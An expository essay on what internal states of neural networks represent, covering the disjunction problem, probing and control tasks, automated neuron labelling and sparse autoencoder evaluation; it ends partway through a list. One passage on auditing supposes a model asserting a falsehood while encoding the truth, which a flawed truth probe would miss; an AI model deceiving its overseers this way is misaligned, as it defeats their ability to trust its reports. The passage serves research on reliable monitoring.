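# What the Internal States of Neural Networks Represent: Reference and Content in Interpretability

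## What it means to say that part of a network represents something

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. Many of its findings are claims that part of a network represents a particular thing. Researchers have reported, for instance, that one pattern of activity inside a language model represents the city of Paris, and that another represents the truth of a statement. Philosophers have argued for decades about what would make such a claim true of a brain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers now face the same question of what makes an internal state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

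### Activations, directions and circuits

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes in stages called layers. At each layer it produces, for each token position, a long list of numbers. This list is the activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to what the previous layers have produced. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation at layer $\ell$, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

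$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. The attention part (Attn) mainly moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the activation at each position separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

A list of $d$ numbers is also a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, which is why researchers talk about directions. A direction $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers. Multiplying each entry of $\phi$ by the matching entry of an activation $h$ and adding the products gives a single number, $\phi^\top h$, which measures how far the activation extends along that direction. A neuron is the special case where $\phi$ has a one in one place and zeros everywhere else. Early work often looked for meaning in single neurons, but many neurons turned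 out to respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network encodes many more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. Barez and colleagues still count this as a hypothesis, partly because neurons with mixed responses can arise even in networks that have enough neurons to give each property its own.

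A circuit is a set of such components or directions, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour.

All of this work uses two tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a model's activations. An intervention is a change that researchers make to an activation while the model is running, to see how the output changes.

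### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its makers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that proposes directions without any prior list of properties. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a longer list $z$, often four to eight times as long:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as $\hat h = W_{\text{out}}z$. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a direction in activation space, so the rebuilt activation is a weighted sum of directions, with the entries of $z$ as the weights. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

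$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

averaged over a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute sizes of the entries of $z$, and so favours solutions in which only a few directions are active at once; $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for that sparsity. It would be more natural to count the non-zero entries, but the count is flat almost everywhere, and training by small adjustments needs a slope to follow.

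Training could lower the penalty without making $z$ sparser, by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ to compensate, so researchers usually hold every column to length one. The penalty also reduces the weights of directions that are plainly present. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

This loss contains only the activation and quantities computed from it, and nothing about bridges, cities or truth. The method produces a dictionary of directions and a record of how strongly each is active on each token. A person or another language model then reads the passages where a direction is most active and writes a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". The label is the first claim about what the direction means. A good label predicts when the direction will be active on new text, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in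 *Position* that this doesn't show that the direction corresponds to the concept the label names.

### Vehicle, content and reference

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the item inside the system that does the representing, such as a rate of firing in a brain or a direction in a network. The content is what the vehicle represents. On a road map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the roads is the content. The two need not resemble each other (a direction that represents red has no colour), and they call for separate research. Research on content might ask whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things, while research on vehicles might ask whether single neurons or directions across many neurons do the representing.

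The interpretability literature has often used the word "feature" both for the part of a network that represents something and for the thing it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher who works on representation, traces this confusion through two influential papers. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors", which places features inside the network. But the same paper describes neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", and those features belong to dogs. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly used "feature" for things a neuron responds to, such as a red colour or a dog's snout, though they also described features as directions.

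More recent definitions place features inside the network but disagree about how much else to require. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts the presence of some concept and has a causal bearing on it. Joshi and colleagues define it as just a subspace and leave open whether it means anything. Their usage is more cautious, and from here on "feature" means a candidate vehicle, usually a direction, and never the property in the world that it might represent. Otherwise, saying "the model has a feature for deception" would assume by definition that the model represents deception, which needs to be tested.

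Content also differs from reference, which is the relation between a vehicle and the particular thing, kind or property it stands for. The standard illustration comes from the logician Gottlob Frege, who pointed out in 1892 that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both name the planet Venus, although a person can understand both names without knowing this. The names have the same reference but present it differently. Two states in a language model could likewise both refer to Paris, one as the capital of France and the other as the city with the Eiffel Tower. Saying "this direction represents Paris" doesn't specify which is meant. It may not even specify whether the direction stands for the city or for a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Williams and colleagues note that loose talk of features tends to hide this difference.

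### The frog's detector

Naming a content can be hard even in a much simpler system. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while moving objects in front of the eye. One group of fibres responded when a small dark object, up to about three degrees across, moved into view. Brightening or dimming the general lighting had no effect on them. They did not respond to a large dark square that entered edge first, but responded well when it entered corner first. A fibre did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, but it fired when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph. The experimenters wrote that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

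The frog's behaviour makes the name attractive. A frog will starve among motionless food, and it leaps at anything insect-sized that moves like an insect, including a dangled scrap of meat. The fibre might represent flies, frog food, or merely small, dark, moving things. In a pond the three mostly coincide, since most small, dark, moving things there are flies, and flies are food. An experimenter can separate them in the laboratory. Suppose the fibre fires at each of the objects below.

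| If the fibre represents | Firing at a fly is | Firing at dangled meat is | Firing at a moving black disc is |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | correct | an error | an error |
| frog food | correct | correct | an error |
| a small, dark, moving thing | correct | correct | correct |

The recordings are the same whichever row one picks, so a list of what makes the fibre fire can't show which row is right. Lettvin and colleagues' rule was to name a fibre after the quality that excites it most, which is close to how interpretability researchers label features today. That rule seems to support the bottom row, according to which the fibre is never wrong, even when the frog leaps at a disc and gets nothing to eat. The name "bug perceiver", however, fits the top row.

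### Fodor's disjunction problem

In 1987, the philosopher Jerry Fodor turned this kind of difficulty into a general objection to the simplest causal theory of content, on which a state represents whatever causes it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone glimpses a piece of crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. To describe this as a mistake, one has to distinguish the content of the person's state (cat) from its target on this occasion (the paper) and say that the two do not match. But on the simple theory, the state also represents paper, because paper caused it. Its content is then "cat or crumpled paper", which fits the paper, so the state is not mistaken. The same reasoning applies to every apparent error, so the theory cannot account for misrepresentation.

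The theory also runs into trouble when nobody has made a mistake. If a friend's talk of a childhood dog reminds someone of a childhood cat, the theory adds talk of dogs to the content of the cat state. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, bring the problem to machine learning with the example of a state that dogs normally trigger and that a horse triggers in poor light. They add that a chain of causes connects the dog to the state, including the light that the dog reflects and the pattern that this light makes on the eye, and that causation alone does not determine which link the state represents.

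Identifying a state's content with its most common cause does not help much. A kitchen smoke alarm goes off for burnt toast far more often than for a house fire, but people still call it a false alarm when toast sets it off. A better repair is to let content depend only on what causes the state in good conditions. This requires specifying which conditions are good without defining them as those in which the state is right. Most later theories of content, including those that appeal to a state's function or to its structural match with the world, can be read as attempts to do this.

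A state misrepresents when it has a content that does not fit the case at hand. If a researcher labels a feature "dog" and it is regularly active on horses, the feature may be misrepresenting horses as dogs. It may also be accurately representing four-legged animals, in which case the researcher's label is wrong.

### The engineering sense and the philosophical sense

The disjunction problem does not arise in much machine learning research, which uses "representation" in a weaker, engineering sense to mean an internal encoding of the input that is useful for learning or for a task. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe the most permissive version, on which any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so heart rate represents excitement. They contrast this with two more demanding notions. One requires the information to be relevant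 to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. The other requires the system to actually use the information.

The permissive notion cannot account for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine a person in prismatic glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. This person's visual system seems to misrepresent where things are, yet it carries as much information about their location as anyone else's, since the flip loses none. The permissive notion also doesn't give each state a single content. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and surface texture, and on the permissive notion it plausibly represents all of them at once.

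In the stronger, philosophical sense, a representation is a state that has a content, which can be wrong, and whose role in the system involves that content. Baker and colleagues do not think that one notion is more correct than the others, since they serve different research projects, and this seems right. But researchers risk collecting evidence for one notion and drawing conclusions about another. Landau and Keren give the example of the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024). Huh's team measured whether pairs of inputs that one model encodes as similar are also encoded as similar by other models. They found that agreement grew as models became larger and better, and proposed that the models are converging on a shared picture of reality. Landau and Keren accept such measurements as comparisons of encodings, but object that agreement between encodings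 does not show what any of them is about. Part of the agreement may also be an artefact. They cite a 2026 reanalysis by Fabian Gröger and colleagues, in which many of the reported effects disappeared after a correction for chance matches, which grow more common with model size.

### Not knowing the content, and there being none to know

When nobody can say what a feature represents, there are two possible explanations. The feature may have a definite content, but researchers have not run the test that would reveal it. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them will not tell them apart, but holding a magnet nearby will. Or the content may be indeterminate, which means that researchers have all the relevant facts and those facts fit several contents equally well.

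The best-known argument for indeterminacy comes from W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is translating an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but undetached rabbit parts and rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life) are also present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the speaker's word for "same". A linguist who prefers "rabbit parts" can translate that word as "belongs to the same animal as", and the speaker's answers will fit either translation.

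The example generalizes to any function $f$ that assigns each object a stand-in, with no two objects sharing one. We reinterpret every name of an object $a$ as a name of $f(a)$, and every predicate $P$ as a predicate $P^*$ that is true of $f(x)$ exactly when $P$ is true of $x$. Then $P^*(f(a))$ is true if and only if $P(a)$ is, so every sentence keeps its truth value even though its words change their reference. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which reference is right, apart from a choice of translation. This conclusion, known as the inscrutability of reference, remains controversial.

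The frog's case is different because a moving black disc fits "small, dark, moving thing" but not "fly". We still lack a principle for deciding whether firing at the disc counts as an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Fred Dretske found the same problem in certain ocean bacteria. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards sediment without oxygen, where they can live, and a bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. When this happens, the magnets may have misrepresented where the safe sediment lies, or correctly indicated the local magnetic north. Dretske thought that their biological function could plausibly be described either way. More biology would not obviously settle the question, and it is also possible that the bacteria represent nothing at all.

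*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* defines the indeterminacy problem as a defect of theories that support several contents where science and common sense give us reason to expect only one. For example, people may disagree about whether a given neuron represents prey, a flying insect or a black dot, but still be reluctant to say that it represents all three. It is much less clear that we are entitled to expect a single content for a direction in a language model.

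### Why auditors need an answer

These distinctions matter for AI safety because some proposed audits depend on them. On a standard definition, lying is asserting something one does not believe, so a lie detector for language models might compare what a model asserts with what its activations show it believes. Williams and colleagues discuss early work of this kind by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true or false, and described their aim as extracting the model's "internal belief".

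Suppose an auditor has a probe that separates true statements from false ones on a test set. The direction it reads might represent truth, or it might represent what most people would say. On a test set of capital cities and chemical elements, these coincide, so the probe would be equally accurate in either case. They differ on popular misconceptions. If the direction tracks popular opinion and the model asserts a misconception, the auditor will conclude that the model believes what it said and report an honest mistake, even if the model has the correct answer encoded elsewhere in its activations. Joshi and colleagues apply the same caution to refusals. A probe that predicts when a model will refuse a request shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but does not by itself show that the model represents refusal there.

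## Content as what makes a component respond

On one long-standing view in philosophy, a state represents what it reliably carries information about. Fred Dretske gave this view its best-known form in 1981. Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature, whether or not anyone is looking. In Dretske's definition, as Goldstein and Levinstein report it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a state $s$ carries the information that $p$ if and only if

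$$P(p \mid s) = 1$$

provided that certain background conditions hold. (For the thermometer, one condition might be that nobody is holding a match to it.) Some later philosophers ask only that the state make $p$ more likely, so that $P(p \mid s) > P(p)$.

This informational view is attractive because it ties content to facts that anyone can measure and that don't depend on who is interpreting the system. It also allows a state to represent something that it doesn't resemble and that the system has never seen or touched. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. They then trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that if representing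 something means carrying information about it, language models face no special obstacle to representing the world.

However, neither version of the definition gives a state a single content, and neither does the permissive notion of representation that Baker and colleagues describe. A state that makes it certain that an animal is a beagle also makes it certain that the animal is a dog and a mammal, and the weaker version allows even more contents.

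The strict definition also leaves no room for error, because a state can carry the information that $p$ only when $p$ is true. Dretske responded by fixing a state's content as what it carried information about at the end of a learning period, so that later occurrences can be wrong. For a neural network, the obvious learning period is training. Suppose that a direction was active only on dogs during training and is now active on a horse in dim light. On Dretske's revised account, this looks like a mistake. But the direction would also have been active during training if a dimly lit horse had appeared then. If we count only the actual training examples, every property they happened to share is a candidate for the content, so the disjunction problem remains.

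### Probing as a measure of information

Probing, which Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, is the research practice closest to the informational view. Researchers run a trained model on texts for which they know some property $z$, such as the tense of the main verb, and record the activation $h$ at one layer. They then train a classifier, the probe, to predict $z$ from $h$, leaving the model unchanged.

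Belinkov describes this as a way of estimating the mutual information between the property and the activation:

$$I(z; h) = H(z) - H(z \mid h)$$

Here $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before looking at the activation, and $H(z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. If half the sentences are in the past tense and half in the present, $H(z)$ is 1 bit. A probe's average log loss on new sentences can fall below $H(z \mid h)$ only by luck in the sample. So a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about tense.

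We learn little about the model from this quantity. The model computes $h$ from the text $x$ alone, so $I(z; h)$ cannot exceed $I(z; x)$, and a layer that preserves the whole sentence carries as much information about $z$ as the sentence does. Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* gives the analogy of a camera, which hasn't learned to classify images just because a network can be trained to classify its photographs.

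Most researchers want to know whether the information is easy to extract, which depends on the probe. Some therefore use only simple probes, usually linear ones. Others, including Tiago Pimentel and colleagues in 2020, have argued that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is there. Each side is right about a different question, but Dretske's definition concerns only how much information is there, regardless of how easy it is to extract.

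A powerful probe can also compute information that researchers then credit to the model. Goldstein and Levinstein raise this possibility for Othello. If the activations preserved only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules during its own training and compute the board from the moves.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task for testing probes. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. No language model can have learned these labels, because they did not exist when it was trained. A probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

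Suppose a test text has 100 words, all of which appeared in the probe's training data. Ninety of them can each be only one part of speech. The other ten are occurrences of "light", six as a noun and four as an adjective. A probe that only memorises the most common tag for each word will get 96 right. On the control task, where "light" has the same arbitrary label all ten times, it will get 100 right, so its selectivity is −4 points. A probe with less capacity to memorise might get 97 right on the real task and 70 on the control, for a selectivity of 27 points. Memorising individual words cannot easily account for the 97, so this probe has probably found something that the activations of nouns have in common.

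Hewitt and Liang found gaps of about this size in ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The table gives the results for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer perceptron, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer perceptron, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

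The three probes are indistinguishable on accuracy alone. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that the first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily identify the word and rely on memorization. Hewitt claims only that this result reopens the question of which layer better represents parts of speech.

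Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but selectivity may be less reliable than that. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe, which scored 74.48% on the control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other evidence in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. The control labels are random, but they depend on which word is present, and activations carry that information. Control accuracy therefore reflects the activations as well as the probe, as ELMo's two layers already suggest.

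Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and are harder to design for properties of whole sentences. Researchers have since adapted them to rule out other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied small networks trained on formal puzzles. When the task was to track whether a count was odd or even, control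 probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. These results rule out particular shortcuts, but a probe may still have found some other property that correlates with the target throughout the dataset.

### Information that the model did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked whether a probe's success shows that a property matters to the model's task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the networks saw only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data and 50% for guessing. The probe could not have succeeded by memorising words, since the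 words that mark tense did not overlap between its training and test sets.

Earlier training partly explains this. The networks started from word embeddings (lists of numbers standing for words) that other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. For a network of the same design, now trained on all the data, replacing these embeddings with random ones lowered the tense probe's accuracy from 82.48% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. In artificial tasks, Ravichander and colleagues found that networks also encoded properties added to the data as pure noise.

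A defender of the informational view can accept all of this and still say that the networks represented tense, because they carried information about it, whether or not they needed it. But a successful probe is not enough to show what a model's output depends on.

### Labelling from activating examples

With a probe, researchers choose a property and look for it in the activations. They can also start from a component, such as a neuron or a sparse autoencoder's feature, and label it with the property it responds to, which they usually identify from the inputs on which the component is most active. Labelling rests on the same informational idea as probing, that a component represents whatever its activity indicates.

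Large models have far too many components for people to label by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the job for GPT-2 XL, a small model by later standards. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps, which come to the following for each neuron:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and record how active the neuron is on each token.
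2. Show GPT-4 the twenty passages on which the neuron is most active, together with its activity, and ask for a short label.
3. Give GPT-4 the label without the activity and ask it to predict how active the neuron will be on each token of a set of test passages.
4. Score the label by the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the vast majority of labels for the 307,200 neurons scored poorly. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but most of these belonged to neurons that OpenAI called "not very interesting". Scores also fell when the researchers applied the method to larger models.

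Predicting activity token by token takes a lot of compute, and later work mostly uses tests that need less, which Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues introduced in 2024. In detection scoring, a language model acting as judge receives a label and a set of passages and predicts which passages activate the component. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the judge predicts whether the component is active on the marked tokens. Researchers often report the result as the probability that the judge ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance level.

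In all these methods, a language model writes the label, and the same model or another one scores it. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that there are no known correct answers to check the labels or scores against. Different scoring methods can also give conflicting results for the same label. Kim and colleagues use agreement between several independent labels and scores as a proxy for accuracy, but acknowledge that the models may agree because they share biases.

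### One neuron on three datasets

Before the method was automated, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how activating examples can mislead. They studied neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. The neuron seemed to have a simple meaning on any one dataset, but a different one on each. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences opened with a date and then reported an event. The top sentences from a collection of novels described a character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

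To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained those furthest along a random direction in activation space, and others were random draws. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and only 14% of the random draws. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

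The figure for random directions is more damaging, because a direction picked at random yields a coherent label as often as a neuron does, though nobody thinks BERT learned to use it. Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood and resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own part of the space, so with a new dataset those sentences come from a different neighbourhood.

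Some properties did change steadily along a direction. For example, the word "quick" became rarer in Quora questions as neuron 275's activity rose. This kind of evidence uses the whole range of activity, not only the top ten sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets to avoid this illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly addresses the problem by drawing its examples from a large collection of varied texts. Each set of top examples came from at least two sources in the collection, so a consistent pattern among them is stronger evidence. The paper concedes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron is most active only on one kind of text.

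### Testing the labels for errors

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the best of the automatic labels from Bills and colleagues. They took 300 neurons at random from those with scores of at least 0.8 and treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all and only the text that fits the label. The neurons were active on 64% of the text that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the text that activated them fitted those labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on a sentence about Thursday and active on a sentence about Philadelphia.

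A label can score above 0.8 and still be wrong often, because the passages used for scoring may not include the cases it gets wrong. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001", so the label is wrong about half of what it covers. The original score used ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activity and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", which fits the label, so the error can show up only if one of the random five contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of this is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%, and the label would get a perfect score nearly every time. Among the 300 real labels, the original score had almost no relation to accuracy on the new test (a correlation of −0.1).

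Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affect what the model does. In one example of the method, the model completes "The year after 2023 is", but with a neuron's activity replaced by its value from a run on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001. On most tasks, swapping the neurons that GPT-4 had labelled with the relevant concept had about as much effect as swapping random neurons. Swapping neurons with labels about numbers had more effect. On every task, choosing neurons by how well their activity matched the concept worked far better than using GPT-4's labels, so the information was often present in the neurons. But no single neuron was enough to change the model's answer on any task they tested.

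### Random networks with good scores

Another check is to apply the whole procedure to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. A language model then labelled and judged 100 features from each autoencoder.

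For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smaller models, the random versions scored worse than the trained ones, which fits an earlier finding by Trenton Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained from random networks with a single layer. Heap and colleagues also included a version in which each occurrence of a word received new random numbers, so that nothing in the activations consistently marked the word, and its scores were close to chance. The method therefore measures something that can be present without any learning.

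In the random networks, features tended to be active on one token or a few. A random network scrambles its input, but one can still tell which word went in, so a label such as "the word 'river'" can be perfectly accurate and earn a high score. In the trained model, activity spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the features there were responding to something more abstract than a word.

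Korznikov and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. McCann (2026) reports in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* that their random baselines matched trained autoencoders on interpretability scores.

The random networks pose a problem for the informational view but do not refute it. A state in an untrained network can carry information about a word, and a strict informationalist must then say that the state represents the word. Dretske's appeal to a learning period avoids this conclusion, since an untrained network has not had a learning period, but it does so only by adding a condition about history to the condition about information.

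### One label for many features

Even an accurate label may not distinguish one feature from another. McCann calls this descriptive collision in a preprint that reanalyses 722 features from autoencoders trained on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Human experts had labelled these features for a project by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They used only 235 different labels, and gave 101 features the label "plural nouns".

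Picking out one feature from 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.50$ bits of information, or between nine and ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions. If $n_a$ features share the label $a$, someone who reads that label still has $\log_2 n_a$ bits to find. The average over all $N$ features is

$$H(F \mid A) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a = 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

The labels thus supply 6.65 of the 9.50 bits. The remaining 2.85 bits are an average, equivalent to a choice among $2^{2.85}$, or about seven, equally likely candidates. 129 features have a label to themselves, but 101 share the label "plural nouns", which alone contributes 0.93 of the 2.85 bits.

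Detection scoring does not reveal any of this because it scores each feature separately. The judge needs only the label, some passages and a record of where that feature was active. If two features have the same label and are active on the same test passages, they must get the same score, which will be high if the label fits. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" therefore shows that the label predicts this feature's activity well, but not whether it would predict the activity of the other hundred just as well.

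Several features can reasonably share a label. A model might represent plurality in several layers because it needs it in each, and McCann allows for this. But the experts' notes, which describe some features as active in algebra and others in scientific writing or in several languages, suggest that many of the 101 features differ in what they respond to.

The exact numbers call for some caution, since they come from a single-author preprint about one set of labels. McCann's counts for the two models add up to more than 722, even after subtracting the one duplicate the preprint mentions. The fifteen most common labels all concern singulars, plurals and gendered words, so the experts were evidently working in a narrow area of grammar where collisions are likely. But the count treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels, so it misses some overlap. McCann expects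 automatic labels to collide more often than human ones but has not measured this.

### Harder tests and labels based on output

In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence for a feature's label. They consider the evidence weak if the label rests only on selected activating examples, and moderate if the label predicts the feature's activity on new positive and negative examples. For stronger evidence, they ask for tests with hard negatives and proof that the label distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

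A hard negative is an example that resembles the positive cases but lacks the property in the label. For a feature with the label "dog", this might be a passage about wolves or about a toy dog. Testing on hard negatives would have caught many of the errors that Huang and colleagues found, because it covers cases where mistakes are likely. But it does little to solve the disjunction problem. If the feature is also active on horses in poor light, a researcher can revise the label to "dog or dimly lit horse", which predicts the activity better, or keep the label and say that the feature misrepresents horses as dogs. The revised label will always score higher. Hard negatives eliminate candidate contents that predict the wrong activity, and "dog, with occasional errors" is one of the first eliminated.

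McCann's proposal, discrimination scoring, brings in the other features. For a feature $f$, one finds the $k$ features whose activity is most similar. For each such neighbour $g$, one collects pairs of passages, with $f$ but not $g$ active on $t^+$, and $g$ but not $f$ active on $t^-$. The judge sees only the label of $f$ and estimates for each passage how likely $f$ is to be active on it. The score is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher estimate $J$ to the right passage:

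$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\left[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\right]$$

If $f$ is active on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ on plural nouns in recipes, a judge given "both equations have two roots", "chop the onions" and the label "plural nouns" can only guess, and the score will be about 0.5. The label "plural nouns in algebra" would let the judge choose correctly. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the method takes about 32 times as much computation as a detection score, and McCann has not yet tried it. It would favour more detailed labels, but it would also penalise a correct label when two features have the same content. Like hard negatives, it cannot detect errors in the feature's activity, because it too treats that activity as the standard of correctness.

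Labels can also predict what a feature contributes to the text the model generates, rather than describe what activates it. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work on such labels by Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025). In an example from OpenAI's summary, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. A label drawn from activating examples would be the same in both cases, even though the neuron's effects on the output would differ.

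Only the last of these replies helps with the disjunction problem. If the feature that is active on dimly lit horses makes words such as "bark" and "kennel" more likely, its effects suit dogs, not horses. That is a reason to call its activity on the horse a mistake, and it doesn't depend on the list of things that activate the feature. The reply may still leave several candidates for the feature's content, since the same words would suit a wolfhound, a puppy or dogs in general. Different features can share a label that describes their output, as 25 features in McCann's data share "promotes singular verbs". The reply also gives up the idea that information alone fixes content, because the feature's meaning now depends partly on what the rest of the network does with it.

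## Content as what the rest of the network does with a state

On the use view, information becomes content only when the rest of the system uses it. A state can carry valuable information without meeting this condition. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the output of the retina contains enough information to identify an object, but later parts of the brain have to rework the signal before they can act on it. Information may also be in a convenient form that nothing downstream uses, as may have been the case with tense in the networks that encoded it without needing it.

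Philosophers have long required representations to have some kind of causal influence. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Jerry Fodor required in 1975 that genuine representations have causal powers. But nearly every number in an activation influences something, so this requirement is weak. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) adds the condition that the system's operations be sensitive to what the state is about, not just to its position among other states. It is hard to see how a network could meet this condition literally, since each layer only does arithmetic on the numbers it receives. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) cites a more workable version by the philosopher Rosa Cao, which requires that changing a state change behaviour in ways that make sense given the state's supposed content. For example, altering a state that represents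 a subject as plural should turn "are" into "is", not "were".

### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the use view into something researchers can test. A pattern of activations represents a property, relative to a task, if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
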